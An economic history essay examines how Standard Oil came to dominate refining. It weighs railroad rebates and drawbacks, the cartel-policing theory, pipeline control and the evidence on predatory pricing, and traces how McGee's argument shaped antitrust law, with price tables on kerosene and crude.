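The economists Michael Reksulak and William Shughart, in *Of Rebates and Drawbacks* (2011), defend the payments as compensation for services. They argue that Standard's large investments reduced the railroads' costs, and that the railroads shared the benefit. In *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly* (2012), Klein rejects this explanation, which he describes as a recent challenge to the almost universal view that favourable rates were crucial to Standard's growth.

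Large, steady oil shipments did save the railroads money. Lake Shore executives said a freight car took an average of 30 days to go from Cleveland to New York and back when oil cars travelled in mixed trains. If the railroad could count on sixty cars of oil a day, it could run trains of only oil cars and cut the round trip to 10 days. It would then need only a third as many cars, and an investment of $300,000 instead of $900,000.

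Standard also took over work that railroads normally did. It loaded and unloaded the oil, provided terminals, and accepted the risk of fire. It stopped sending oil by water in summer, which gave the Lake Shore steady traffic all year. According to the Cato Institute article, railroads were reluctant to buy tank cars because the cars had few other uses, so Rockefeller built them and leased them to the railroads.

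Crane accepts that Standard saved the railroads money, but objects that nobody has shown that the rebates were proportional to the savings. The Lake Shore's figures allow a rough test. Doane's increase of 30 cents a barrel cost him $24 a carload, which implies that a car held about 80 barrels. At that load, 60 cars a day for 300 days a year would carry about 1.44 million barrels.

If investors wanted a 10% return and a car lasted ten years, saving $600,000 on cars was worth about $120,000 a year, or a little over 8 cents a barrel. Vernon puts the cut in Standard's rate at 75 cents a barrel. The saving on cars can justify only about a ninth of that, so other savings, such as those on labour, terminals and insurance, would have had to be worth about 67 cents a barrel to justify the rest.

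By the same figures, Standard could not have kept its promise alone. Its refinery could have filled fewer than 20 of the 60 cars a day, even if every barrel of crude had become a barrel of kerosene. Tarbell reports that all of Cleveland shipped 1.46 million barrels of refined oil in 1870, almost exactly what 60 cars a day would carry. Standard met its guarantee by adding other refiners' oil to its own. It deserved something for organising the traffic, but its competitors supplied much of the volume that earned the discount.

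However, a rebate can be legitimate even if it doesn't match a cost saving. A railroad has to pay for its track whether or not the trains are full. It gains from any traffic that brings in more than the extra cost of carrying it, so it will cut its price for a customer who could use the canal instead. Such ordinary bargaining could account for much of the 75 cents.

Bargaining is a weaker explanation for some of Standard's other dealings. Crane repeats Granitz and Klein's point that if Standard's lower rate had merely reflected its lower costs, Rockefeller would not have needed to stop the railroads from giving discounts to independent refiners. Standard's lawyers hardly used the cost argument. They stressed that rivals had been offered the same deals, which rather undermines the claim that Standard was unusually cheap to serve.

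### Why would a railroad pay Standard for other people's oil?

Drawbacks are harder to justify than rebates. Reksulak and Shughart suggest that Standard's investments reduced the cost of carrying everyone's oil, so a drawback gave Standard its share of the benefit. They also suggest that competitors found drawbacks harder to discover than ordinary rebates, and so harder to use in bargaining. Econlib (2013) finds the first idea plausible but not fully convincing, and notes that the second explains why Rockefeller would want drawbacks but not why a railroad would grant them.

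Werden (2019), in *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2*, cites an 1887 lawsuit over an Ohio railroad that charged a small refiner $3.50 in freight for every $1 it charged Standard, and paid Standard the $2.50 difference. It is hard to see how Standard could have saved the railroad $2.50 on a shipment that the railroad would have carried for Standard for $1.

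Standard defended one arrangement as payment for a service. The New York Central owned no oil terminals, so it used Standard's. For each barrel that independent refiners sent through them, the railroad paid Standard 18 cents for handling, plus 10% of a freight rate for the use of the property.

Crane thinks the 18 cents may have been a genuine fee but doubts that the 10% was. A percentage of the freight rate has little to do with how long a barrel sits in a warehouse. The contract also calculated the percentage from Standard's own rate before rebates, not from what the independent paid, which made it less attractive for the railroad to give an independent a discount. If Standard's rate was $1.50, Standard received 33 cents on each of the independent's barrels. If the railroad then secretly cut the independent's price from $1.50 to $1.00, it still owed Standard 33 cents, so the payment took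 a third of its revenue from that barrel instead of 22%.

### Was Standard policing a railroad cartel?

Granitz and Klein explain both kinds of payment through the railroads' interests. The three main railroads carrying oil to the coast kept undercutting one another. They could all earn more by agreeing on high rates and fixed shares of the traffic, but each would then be tempted to win extra business with a secret discount. They needed someone to catch and punish any railroad that cheated, and a large refiner could do that by moving its own oil from one railroad to another.

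Suppose the railroads carry 1,000 barrels a day and have agreed that the Pennsylvania will carry 450 and the other two 275 each. The Erie secretly offers some independents a discount and takes 50 barrels from the Pennsylvania. Standard responds by moving 50 of its own barrels from the Erie to the Pennsylvania. The Erie is back to 275 barrels but now earns less on 50 of them, so it would have done better to keep to the agreement.

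This works only if the refiner has plenty of oil to move. The railroads therefore had a reason to help Standard grow. On Granitz and Klein's account, they did so by charging other refiners rates high enough to make them sell and to keep new refiners out. The rebates and drawbacks were Standard's share of the profits.

The South Improvement contract fits this theory well. The daily waybills would have shown the company which railroad was carrying whose oil. If a railroad gave any outsider a discount, it had to take the same amount per barrel off the company's rate. If the members shipped nine barrels out of ten, a railroad that cut its price by 20 cents on the tenth barrel would lose another $1.80 on the other nine.

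Drawbacks also helped deter secret discounts, a common problem with such agreements. A buyer usually has no reason to report a secret discount, but as a reader of Econlib observed, a refiner that is paid from its rivals' high freight rates has a stake in keeping those rates high. Because the rebate and the drawback were equal, Standard could also ship oil under another company's name without losing money, so a railroad that offered a secret discount to a supposed independent might have been offering it to Standard.

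Rockefeller's testimony is evidence that Standard did balance the traffic. He said the agreements often made him send oil to Philadelphia when he would rather have sent it to New York. Standard's lawyers mentioned this to show how burdensome the agreements were, and a firm that bore such a burden would expect something in return.

Granitz and Klein also argue that Standard had no independent market power in refining. They report that Standard lost its power over prices whenever the railroad cartel broke down. If that power had come from large plants, it should have survived these breakdowns.

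Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls this the dominant theory but disputes it, and argues that nobody has yet fully explained Standard's success. The subtitle, *Dominance Against Competing Cartels*, suggests that Standard won its position by competing against cartels rather than serving one. Priest also stresses that Standard dominated refining before it extended its control to pipelines.

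As Crane points out, the theory is awkward because Standard Oil and the railroads each helped the other gain market power. A company normally wants its suppliers to compete, and suppliers don't want to depend on a single customer. The railroads must have thought the immediate profits were worth the risk of dealing with a much stronger customer later.

The cartel theory also does not explain why the railroads picked Standard. Any refiner with enough oil could have done the job, and Standard already had the largest refinery in the largest refining city. Its early growth, which came partly from efficient plants, may therefore have qualified it for favours that had nothing to do with efficiency. The cartel theory still explains the drawbacks and the protection against competitors better than cost savings do.

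### From railroads to pipelines

The first oil pipelines were short and carried crude from the wells to the nearest railroad. Standard's strongest competitor in this business was the Empire Transportation Company, which the Pennsylvania Railroad backed. When Empire began to move into refining, Standard joined the Erie and the New York Central in a costly fight against it. The Pennsylvania gave up in 1877 and sold Empire to Standard. According to Tarbell's *Strengthening the Foundations*, this gave Rockefeller control of the entire pipeline system of the Oil Regions. Four railroads then formed a new pool to share the traffic, and Standard began to collect drawbacks on other people's shipments.

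Long pipelines soon made the railroads much less important for moving crude oil. The Tidewater Company completed the first one across the Allegheny Mountains in 1879, and Standard then built its own lines to Cleveland and the coast. By the 1900s Standard had more than 40,000 miles of pipe.

Wide pipes save metal for the same reason large tanks do. Doubling a pipe's diameter doubles the metal in each mile but quadruples the space inside. One wide pipe can therefore carry oil more cheaply than two narrow ones, so a route between an oil field and a port may well be a natural monopoly.

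Competing refiners could have shared in that saving if Standard had carried their oil at a reasonable price. Fetter's *Source Book In Economics* reprints the Bureau of Corporations' finding that Standard in effect refused to carry oil for independents. Where it did quote a price, it charged at least as much as the railroads, although pumping oil cost far less than hauling it by rail. If the railroad charged 45 cents a barrel, for instance, and pumping cost 15, a rival paid 45 cents either way and Standard had an advantage of 30 cents.

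According to the Bureau, Standard also used several methods to stop others from building their own lines:

- It went to court against them, and bought up strips of land that lay in their way.
- Friendly railroads refused to let the new pipes cross their tracks, and changed their freight rates to take business from them.
- In the small areas that a competing line reached, Standard paid well-owners extra for their crude, so that the line would have little to carry.

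Standard used these methods to prevent any effective competing line from emerging between the older oil fields and the Atlantic, or to destroy or absorb those that did.

The Bureau believed that a refiner could not become important if it depended on railroads for crude. Most independents had to stay close to the oil fields and sell in the small area around them, while Standard could pipe crude to refineries near the big cities and ports. The Bureau was collecting evidence against Standard, but the locations of the refineries were easy to check.

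Standard's pipelines made transport cheaper, but a rival with its own pipeline or fair access to Standard's could have had the same saving. Standard's advantage lasted because it controlled who could use its pipelines, which hindered its competitors.

### Was freight a sideshow?

Vernon concludes that transport was "a sideshow" compared with scale and efficiency. The cut of 75 cents a barrel came to about 2 cents a gallon, while the refining margin (the price of refined oil minus the price of the crude needed to make it) was about 8 cents in 1872. Vernon also says that between 1863 and 1872, scale and better technology reduced costs 16 times as much as cheaper shipping did.

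Vernon does not show how he got the figure of 16, but it matches the fall in the refining margin. The margin fell by 32 cents, or 16 times 2, from a high of 40 cents a gallon in the early 1860s. Part of the fall was in profits rather than costs. Tarbell says in *The Price of Oil* that refiners were used to making 25 to 50% or more on each gallon until too many refineries opened and competition brought the margin down.

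More importantly, every surviving refiner went through the same fall. An improved still that everyone adopts lowers the price of kerosene without helping one firm beat another. To explain why Standard won, we need to compare its costs with its rivals' costs at the same date.

Freight also took up much more of the 8 cents than Vernon's comparison implies, since refiners had to pay for transport out of their margin. Alexander paid 25 cents after the rebate on each barrel of crude, and $1.33 on each barrel of kerosene he sent east. He needed two barrels of crude to make one of kerosene, so his freight came to $1.83 per barrel of kerosene, or nearly 4 cents a gallon.

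The table compares the possible cost differences between Standard and a rival. It uses the South Improvement contract's figure of 47 gallons to a barrel of kerosene, so Vernon's 75 cents a barrel comes to 1.6 cents a gallon. The first row converts the plant costs from the previous section to costs per gallon of kerosene, assuming that half the crude becomes kerosene and that the whole cost is assigned to the kerosene.

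| Source of the difference | Per barrel | Cents per gallon of kerosene |
|---|---|---|
| Typical smaller plant, about 1880 | $0.19–0.28 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Rebate from April 1872, in Tarbell | $0.25 | 0.5 |
| Alexander's rate against Standard's rumoured rate, 1870 | $0.43 | 0.9 |
| Lake Shore cut, if rivals got no discount | $0.75 | 1.6 |
| South Improvement rates, never charged | $1.30 | 2.8 |

If Flagler told the truth about 1870, the third row should be close to zero. The fourth is probably too high, because Vernon says smaller refiners also got discounts, though smaller ones. A reasonable range for the freight advantage in the early 1870s is therefore almost nothing to about a cent a gallon. Even the 25-cent rebate was worth as much as the whole cost advantage of a larger plant.

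Whether efficiency or freight gave Standard the larger advantage depended on the rival. A small refiner who bought barrels instead of making them lost another 1.5 cents a gallon, so against such firms Standard's efficiency probably mattered more than freight. Large refiners made their own barrels and ran plants much like Standard's, so freight may have been Standard's only large advantage over them. Standard needed to absorb these large refiners to control nine tenths of the industry.

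The Cato Institute article is partly right that the rebates were a benefit of scale, but the savings from full trains don't explain the drawbacks. Tarbell wrote that special privileges were the "determining factor" in Standard's monopoly but could not account for its success by themselves.

A rebate worth half a cent a gallon was also twice the profit that the Bureau estimated Standard needed to earn a 10% return on its refineries. Standard therefore had ample room to set prices low enough to keep out competitors, even one with a refinery as well run as its own.

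## Did Standard Oil sell below its own costs or only below its rivals' costs?

Suppose Standard spends 1.0 cent to refine and ship a gallon of kerosene, and a rival spends 1.5 cents. The rebate of April 1872, or a typical difference in plant size, would have produced a gap of about that half cent. Both firms pay the same for crude, so the table leaves it out of costs and prices.

| Price, cents a gallon | Standard's profit | Rival's profit |
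|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | –0.2 |
| 0.9 | –0.1 | –0.6 |

At 1.3 cents a gallon, Standard makes money while its rival loses money, which is limit pricing. At 0.9 cents, Standard loses money too, and the sale is predatory if Standard hopes to recoup the loss later. The rival can see the price but not Standard's costs, so it may sincerely complain of predation in either case.

Limit pricing is better at keeping out new refiners than at removing existing ones. Suppose 0.3 of the rival's 1.5 cents is the return its owners need on the money already invested in the refinery. At a price of 1.3 cents, nobody would build another refinery like it. But that price still covers the rival's running costs of 1.2 cents, so the owners lose less by staying open than by closing. Standard could force the refinery to close by charging 1.1 cents and still make a small profit. If the rival's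 running costs were only 0.9 cents, Standard would have to sell at a loss, buy the refinery, or wait for it to wear out.

### Why McGee thought predation made no sense

For more than forty years after the 1911 judgment, most lawyers and economists believed that Standard had sold below cost to ruin its competitors. McGee believed it too. Then Aaron Director of the University of Chicago Law School predicted, without looking at the evidence, that Standard had never systematically sold below cost. McGee checked and came to agree with him.

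The argument is that a dominant firm loses more than its rivals when everyone sells at a loss, because it sells more. Suppose every refiner's cost is 1.0 cent a gallon, and Standard pushes the price down to 0.9 cents. If Standard sells 75 million gallons a year and its rivals sell 25 million, Standard loses $75,000 a year and its rivals together lose $25,000. To force the price down, Standard would also have to take customers from its rivals, which would raise its share of the losses. If the rivals closed temporarily, Standard would have to supply the whole market at a loss, and they could reopen when the price rose again.

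Bankrupting a rival doesn't remove its refinery. Somebody else can buy the plant cheaply and restart it, or hold it until Standard offers a good price. The rival's managers also keep their skills and can return to the business. McGee concluded that it would be cheaper to buy the rival than to fight a price war first. Standard could start charging the monopoly price at once, and could offer the seller part of what Standard would have lost in the price war.

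A Standard manager told the manager of Cornplanter, an independent refiner, to sell less kerosene around St. Paul, Minnesota, or Standard would run his company out of business. The Cornplanter manager replied that if Standard cut its price, "I will cut you for 200 miles around", and make Standard supply all the oil at the lower price. He testified that Standard did not carry out its threat.

But the argument depends on equal costs, which is why McGee treats a large cost advantage as a case of natural monopoly instead. With the costs in the first table, Standard still loses $75,000 at a price of 0.9 cents, but its rivals now lose $150,000. Standard would do better to charge 1.1 cents, earning $75,000 while its rivals lost $100,000.

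Predatory pricing is therefore expensive for a firm with the same costs as its rivals, and usually unnecessary for one with much lower costs. It would have been most useful to Standard against large, efficient refiners, especially where they could ship as cheaply as Standard could.

### What McGee found in the trial record

The record of the federal lawsuit has more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits. McGee looked up every refinery that Standard was known to have bought and found no case in which it had used predatory pricing to force the owner to sell. The government's lawyers had called the combination of independent companies the "principal means" of monopoly. They counted purchases of 123 refineries, 24 pipeline businesses and 64 companies that only marketed oil. Standard made about half of its acquisitions after 1879, when it already dominated refining.

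Some owners made large profits by selling to Standard. David Reighard started the Empire Oil Works in Pittsburgh in 1875 or 1876 and sold it to Standard ten years later. In 1887 he built another Pittsburgh refinery, the Globe. He ran it for less than two years, then sold it to Standard along with a large refinery he was still building in Philadelphia. These last two plants had cost him $200,000 to $250,000 each. Standard paid $50,000 in cash plus trust certificates with a face value of $1,224,800, a total of about 2.5 to 3.2 times their cost. Reighard testified that the bonus equalled the profits he could have made in 15 or 20 years.

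Reighard's success supports McGee's claim that Standard preferred to buy rivals, but it also shows a weakness in that policy. If Standard pays $1.27 million for refineries that cost at most $500,000, other people have a reason to build refineries and sell them to Standard. A company in that position might fight a few price wars to discourage them, even if each war cost more than the refinery was worth.

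McGee thought a price war in Colorado came closest to predation. Two local refiners, United and Florence, sold all their kerosene to Continental, Standard's marketing company in the region. Some of their shareholders then started a third refiner, the Rocky Mountain Oil Company. Continental declined to buy its output, and a price war began. Rocky Mountain gave up after about two years, around 1894. One former Standard employee described this as a successful attack on a competitor.

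McGee suggests instead that United and Florence had agreed to limit their output in return for a share of Standard's monopoly profits, and that their shareholders used Rocky Mountain to sell more than their quota. Afterwards the two refiners raised the price they charged Continental, so he doubts that they had lost. He also points out that independent companies built two new refineries in the region in 1905 and 1906.

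Most of the testimony about price cuts concerned local dealers, many of whom sold kerosene from a horse-drawn wagon. McGee counts fewer than ten whose sale or disappearance might have been related to Standard's prices. In Cleveland, a witness said Standard's delivery wagons had driven out the independent peddlers. A Standard manager replied that the number of peddlers had fallen from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908, while the number of natural-gas meters in the city had risen from none to almost 84,000. Gas could replace kerosene for lighting and heating, so many of the peddlers would probably have lost their trade anyway.

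### Did McGee test the right thing?

Showing whether Standard sold below cost requires comparing its prices with its costs. Leslie objects that McGee never made this comparison and never said which measure of cost he meant. McGee often argued instead that the rival had started the price war or had survived it. But Standard could have answered a rival's price cut by selling at a loss, and a rival can survive predatory pricing.

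Leslie also objects to how McGee treated conflicting witnesses. H. C. Boardman, who had worked for Standard in Augusta, Georgia, testified that it cut prices there to drive out competitors. He said one dealer had given up and several larger companies had withdrawn. McGee answers that other witnesses disputed this, and that even Boardman said Standard cut prices only "as last resort". Leslie points out that selling below cost as a last resort is still selling below cost.

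The second example comes from Paris, Illinois. A former employee named Maywood Maxon said that Standard had forced out an independent dealer in 1899 after a year of rebates and price cuts. A Standard executive denied it, and McGee does not discuss the case further. Leslie replies that the denial proves only that the two men disagreed.

McGee adds in his footnotes that Maxon wanted revenge on Standard. He also reports that Boardman opened his own oil business in Augusta with $3,000 after Standard fired him in 1904, won a third of the city's trade, and made a profit every month. If Standard had used predation to drive competitors out of Augusta, it did not keep competitors out for long. But Boardman's later profits don't show whether Standard's earlier prices covered its costs, and the evidence doesn't settle that question for either town.

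Leslie is right that McGee's method cannot show that Standard always sold above cost, though it can show that there is little evidence of refiners being ruined.

### The evidence for sales below cost

Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, reread the same trial record and concluded that it contains "considerable evidence" of predatory pricing. Leslie repeats many of their examples:

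- The manager who set prices in Minnesota acknowledged that Standard had sold oil there at a loss for most of 1903 and 1904.
- Standard's sales agent for New York State said that it priced below its own costs "if we were forced to".
- In the Midwest, an agent trying to take business from Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle once cut the price from 12 cents a gallon to 5, when freight alone cost 2 cents.

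The testimony about Minnesota is strong evidence of a loss, because it came from the person who set the prices and had no obvious reason to invent one. The Midwestern case is harder to judge. The price left 3 cents to cover crude, refining and selling, and whether that was enough depends on the price of crude at the time.

Dalton and Esposito also read the Colorado episode differently. After Rocky Mountain left, kerosene returned to 15 cents a gallon, its price before the company arrived, and independents built no new refineries there for eleven years. That gave Standard plenty of time to earn back its losses. Even if McGee is right that Rocky Mountain was cheating on a cartel, Standard could have used below-cost prices to punish it.

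In Boston, Standard fought a price war with Cornplanter until the two agreed to share the market, and the price rose from 6.5 to 10 cents within days. On Dalton and Esposito's reading, Standard sold below its own variable costs, and Cornplanter had to give up 80% of its Boston sales. McGee stresses that Cornplanter survived and that its capital grew from $10,000 to $450,000 in twenty years. Both accounts can be true, since a price war may be meant to make a competitor less aggressive rather than to destroy it.

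Their total should be discounted somewhat, however. Leslie, who agrees with much of their case, points out that their definition of predation is broad enough to include cutting the price below an entrant's price until the entrant leaves, then raising it again. A low-cost firm could do this without losing money. Some of their examples may therefore be limit pricing, like the price of 1.3 cents in the first table.

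The Bureau of Corporations did compare prices with costs, in a 1907 report that McGee does not mention. It found that in 1896 Standard's affiliate in St. Louis, the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, cut its prices to fight new competitors, turning a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon into a loss of 1.3 cents. If the price war had lasted a year and sales had then stayed the same, Waters-Pierce could have recovered that loss with six or seven months of its old profits.

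But the Bureau wrote that Standard's prices were "comparatively seldom" so low that the company made no profit, and that its advantage in freight rates alone was often larger than a fair profit. In the South, it said, Standard could make a large profit at prices that left independents with none. The Bureau wanted to show that Standard had behaved badly, so it had little reason to understate how often the company sold at a loss. Its findings suggest that Standard mostly used limit pricing and rarely sold at a loss.

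Private letters collected by Rockefeller's biographers suggest that losses may have been more common. In 1878 Rockefeller wrote that "a good sweating" would be healthy for refiners who refused to sell, and that having others watch was "not money lost to us." The biographer Ron Chernow cites an 1886 letter in which a Standard executive implied that a quarter of the company's oil was selling at cost or less. Selling at cost is not predation, though, so even that letter does not show how much oil Standard sold at a loss.

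### Could Standard limit its losses?

In his calculation, McGee assumes that a dominant firm has to cut its price to every customer, but Standard often didn't. Leslie describes how Standard paid railway clerks and rivals' employees for information about independent shipments, and kept a card index of who was buying from whom. Its agents could then offer low prices only to those customers.

Standard also sold through companies that pretended to be independent. It used as many as seven of them against the Red C Oil Manufacturing Company, which sold kerosene in the South. These companies could undercut Red C without Standard's own customers learning that cheaper oil was available.

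Suppose again that every refiner's cost is 1.0 cent, but Standard offers the 0.9-cent price only to its rivals' customers, who buy 25 million gallons. If Standard wins them all, it loses $25,000 instead of $75,000. If the rivals keep their customers by matching the offer, they lose the $25,000 and Standard loses almost nothing. Targeted cuts could therefore remove the disadvantage of being large.

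McGee replies that these companies were too small to matter. More than half were peddling businesses with perhaps two or three wagons, and most soon closed. Standard said it used them to test direct sales to households, or to bring down the prices of local retailers who were overcharging. Red C kept growing despite the attacks, and Standard tried twice to buy it. The method could reduce the cost of a price war, but it did not guarantee that Standard would win.

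### Why might a firm sell at a loss on purpose?

Since the 1980s economists have developed several theories in which predation is profitable even when the firm has no cost advantage. *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, explains one based on borrowing. A bank can't easily tell whether a refinery is losing money because of a price war or because its managers are incompetent, and it may stop lending in either case. A dominant firm with plenty of cash can therefore outlast a smaller one that is just as efficient. This contradicts the argument, made by economists who followed McGee, that an efficient rival could survive any price war on borrowed money.

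Another theory, which fits a company that sold oil in thousands of towns, is that a reputation for price wars keeps competitors away. Suppose a firm operates in 20 towns. It earns 10 in each town where it has no competitor, earns 4 where it shares the market, and loses 5 where it fights a price war. Fighting instead of sharing leaves the firm 9 worse off in any one town. But if price wars in the first two towns frighten competitors away from the other 18, the firm gives up 18 in the first two and gains 108 in the rest.

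The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this reasoning has a flaw. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the firm will share the market, and the competitor there knows it. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore wouldn't frighten that competitor, so the firm has no reason to fight there either. The same logic applies to every earlier town, back to the first. According to *Economic Rationality and the Areeda-Turner Rule* (Comanor and Frech, 2015), Selten himself doubted that real companies behave this way and expected them to fight early entrants.

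The argument also fails if competitors are unsure of the firm's costs. A high-cost firm can then cut its price to look like a low-cost one, and a competitor may decide that entry is hopeless. Standard's competitors were in roughly this position because they did not know what rebates it received.

Predation has occurred in some laboratory experiments but not in others. Comanor and Frech report that a 1985 experiment with a single market produced no predation. In a 1994 experiment with several markets, potential entrants did not know the established firm's costs. When some established firms had low costs and others high, the high-cost firms fought early entrants every time. Even when every established firm had high costs, predation occurred in 85% of the games. The players were not running real companies, but the experiments show that people will take losses to build a reputation.

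Price wars can also make takeovers cheaper. McGee thought this unlikely, because a low price that everyone knows is temporary should not much reduce a refinery's long-run value. He suggested checking what dominant firms had paid for companies they were accused of attacking. Economists later did this for two other trusts of the same period.

### Tests on tobacco and sugar

James Duke's American Tobacco Company made cigarettes before it moved into chewing tobacco, or "plug". According to Burns, it came to dominate that trade too after a "plug war" in the mid-1890s. Burns's 1986 study used data on every company that American Tobacco bought between 1891 and 1906. Comanor and Frech report his finding that the alleged predation let American Tobacco pay less for the companies it had attacked and, through the reputation it gained, for others that sold without a fight.

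The sugar industry allows a direct comparison of prices and costs. In 1887, the Sugar Trust combined 18 firms with 80% of the industry's capacity, and the price of refined sugar rose 16%. Two groups of newcomers built large refineries, and each faced a price war that lasted about two years. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) calculates the trust's cost of refining another hundred pounds of sugar during those wars.

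Refiners needed about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined sugar, and the other costs that varied with output came to about 26 cents. The marginal cost of 100 pounds was therefore

c = $0.26 + 1.075 × (price of 100 pounds of raw sugar)

If raw sugar cost $4.00, for example, marginal cost would be $4.56. Genesove and Mullin found long periods in both price wars when the price was at or below marginal cost. Prices were also lower than their estimates of what ordinary competition would have produced. This was true even when they assumed that refiners had no running costs apart from raw sugar.

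The price wars paused in summer, when people bought more sugar and the trust's losses from fighting grew relative to its rivals'. Both wars ended with the trust taking over a newcomer and some smaller refiners, for less than Genesove and Mullin think it would otherwise have paid. The trust therefore gained something from its losses, contrary to McGee's view that predation would be irrational. But most newcomers still made money overall, as Reighard had in oil.

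Large sugar refineries had less of a cost advantage than Standard did. A sugar merchant testified that the largest could save at most 3 to 5 cents per hundred pounds, about 1% of the price. The sugar trust therefore couldn't undersell efficient newcomers without losing money, whereas Standard often could because it had cheaper freight and pipelines. The sugar study shows that predation can be profitable, but it gives no reason to think that Standard used it as often.

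Timing also limits how much of Standard's dominance predation can explain. The clearest examples, in Colorado, St. Louis and Minnesota, come from the 1890s and 1900s, and Standard had controlled about nine tenths of refining since 1879. Selling at a loss may have helped it defend that position, but there is much less evidence that it sold at a loss in the 1870s, when it was buying most of its large competitors.

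### How McGee's argument entered the law

In *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation*, Giocoli (2022) explains why Chicago scholars chose Standard Oil as a target. Director thought judges were condemning companies for being large, then justifying the decision with a list of supposedly abusive practices. The 1911 case gave this approach its historical authority. If even Standard had not used predatory pricing, judges would have less reason to see it in every large company's price cuts.

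Other studies seemed to support McGee. Roland Koller examined federal antitrust cases going back to 1890 and found 23 with enough evidence to judge. He thought companies had attempted predation in seven of them and succeeded in four. But Richard Zerbe and Donald Cooper reviewed much the same material and found predation in 27 of 40 cases. Bolton and colleagues add that both counts miss disputes that the parties settled and victims who sold out instead of suing.

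The Supreme Court adopted the sceptical view in *Matsushita* (1986), a case about Japanese television manufacturers. An American competitor accused them of selling cheaply in the United States and paying for it with high prices in Japan. The Court sided with the manufacturers and cited McGee and others for a consensus that predatory schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". Leslie observes that the Court relied on McGee's account of Standard Oil over the one in its own 1911 opinion.

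In *Brooke Group* (1993), a dispute between cigarette makers, the Supreme Court held that a company accusing a competitor of predatory pricing must prove that the competitor priced below an appropriate measure of its own costs and was likely to recoup its losses later. The Court did not choose a measure of cost. Lower courts often use average variable cost, which leaves out fixed costs such as the plant. They are following a rule that the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed in 1975.

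This test makes limit pricing lawful. At a price of 1.3 cents, Standard would win no matter how many refiners it ruined. At 0.9 cents, it would lose only if the plaintiff also showed that Standard was likely to recoup its losses. The same test would apply to an AI company that sold subscriptions for less than they cost to provide.

Courts have good reason to be cautious, because low prices benefit buyers whatever the motive, and companies afraid of being sued might compete less. But the test is very hard to meet. Comanor and Frech cite a count of 314 federal decisions on predatory pricing between *Matsushita* and 2009. The accuser won none of them on the merits, though some of the claims were no doubt weak.

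Comanor and Frech also describe a case in which a company drove out rivals with lower costs. American Airlines spent 8.54 cents per seat-mile in the 1990s, while one of its new competitors in Dallas spent 4.32. American cut its fares and added flights until its rivals left, then raised fares again. Although American had given up profits to remove these rivals, the court found that it had not broken the rule, because its prices had not fallen below an appropriate measure of cost.

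Standard's rebates would also make it unclear which cost to use. Leslie notes that some of its prices covered its costs only because the railroads refunded part of the freight charges. Suppose Standard's cost in the first table is 1.0 cent after a rebate of 0.5 cents. At a price of 1.3 cents, it makes 0.3 cents with the rebate and would lose 0.2 cents without it. A court that counted only what Standard paid after the rebate would find the sale profitable, so a ruined competitor would have to challenge the rebate instead of the price.

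## What did Standard Oil charge once it dominated, and why did its share fall?

While Standard Oil was taking over the industry, the price of a gallon of kerosene for export in New York fell from 30 cents in 1866 to 8 cents in 1879. According to the Cato Institute article, the government overlooked in its lawsuit what consumers gained from Rockefeller's cost cutting. To judge that claim, we need to know how much of the price drop came from cheaper crude oil, how much from a smaller refining margin, and what several efficient refiners would have charged instead.

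### Crude prices and the refining margin

*The Trust Problem in the United States* (Jones, 1921) reprints the Bureau of Corporations' yearly average prices in cents per gallon. The margin had to cover transport, refining, the barrel and the refiner's profit.

| Year | Crude at the well | Kerosene for export, New York | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1866 | 6.33 | 30.08 | 23.75 |
| 1870 | 8.08 | 22.96 | 14.88 |
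| 1873 | 3.75 | 15.71 | 11.96 |
| 1876 | 5.51 | 17.22 | 11.71 |
| 1879 | 2.04 | 8.09 | 6.05 |
| 1880 | 2.24 | 9.15 | 6.91 |
| 1887 | 1.59 | 6.73 | 5.14 |
| 1894 | 1.99 | 5.19 | 3.20 |
| 1900 | 3.22 | 8.46 | 5.24 |
| 1905 | 3.32 | 7.22 | 3.90 |

The Bureau's series ends in 1905. Williamson and colleagues use a slightly different series, in which the New York wholesale price averaged 9.1 cents in 1905–09 and 8.1 cents in 1910–14.

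Between 1870 and 1879 the price of kerosene fell by 14.9 cents a gallon. The price of crude fell by 6.0 cents, and the margin between the two fell by 8.8 cents. Subtracting one price from the other assumes that a gallon of crude made a gallon of kerosene, but Tarbell puts the yield from Pennsylvania crude at 74%, counting both the export grade and the better grade sold at home. A gallon of kerosene therefore took about 1.35 gallons of crude. On that basis, cheaper crude accounts for about 8 of the 15 cents. Sales of by-products complicate the calculation, but crude accounts for at least two fifths of the fall.

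The margin fell fastest before Standard dominated. It dropped 11.8 cents between 1866 and 1873, when many refiners were still competing, and 8.1 cents over the next 32 years. Most of that later drop came by 1879, and cheaper freight may explain nearly all of it. According to Jones, shipping a gallon of kerosene from the Pennsylvania fields to New York cost 4 cents in 1874 and as little as 1 cent in 1879, when the railroads were slashing their rates. The margin fell 3 cents over the same years.

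From 1879 to 1905, with Standard in control, the price of kerosene fell by less than a cent. The margin shrank by about 2 cents, but crude became more expensive. Lamoreaux describes the price after the 1870s as essentially flat after inflation.

### Three attempts to make oil dear

Yearly averages don't show some short periods of very high prices. Tarbell's *The Price of Oil* dates the first to 1872, when Rockefeller organised an association of refiners to limit output. The margin rose from 13.6 cents in June to 17.7 cents in November (in paper dollars, which were worth less than the gold dollars the Bureau used). Members soon produced more than they had agreed to, and the association collapsed in July 1873.

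The second attempt came in the winter of 1876–77, when Rockefeller's new alliance claimed nine tenths of the country's refining. Crude was scarce and its price was rising, but the alliance raised the price of kerosene much further. By the end of 1876 crude cost about 9 cents a gallon and kerosene about 29. One of the alliance's leaders told Tarbell he had sold a cargo for 35 cents a gallon that cost him less than 10. The Cleveland refiners Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle, who had joined the alliance, made 34 cents a barrel in 1875 and $2.52 a barrel, or about 5 cents a gallon, in the year from July 1876.

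Profits like these encouraged refiners to exceed their quotas and outsiders to enlarge their plants. The Empire Transportation Company added refineries to its pipelines. Foreign buyers threatened to import crude and refine it themselves. By 1879 the margin had fallen as low as 5 cents.

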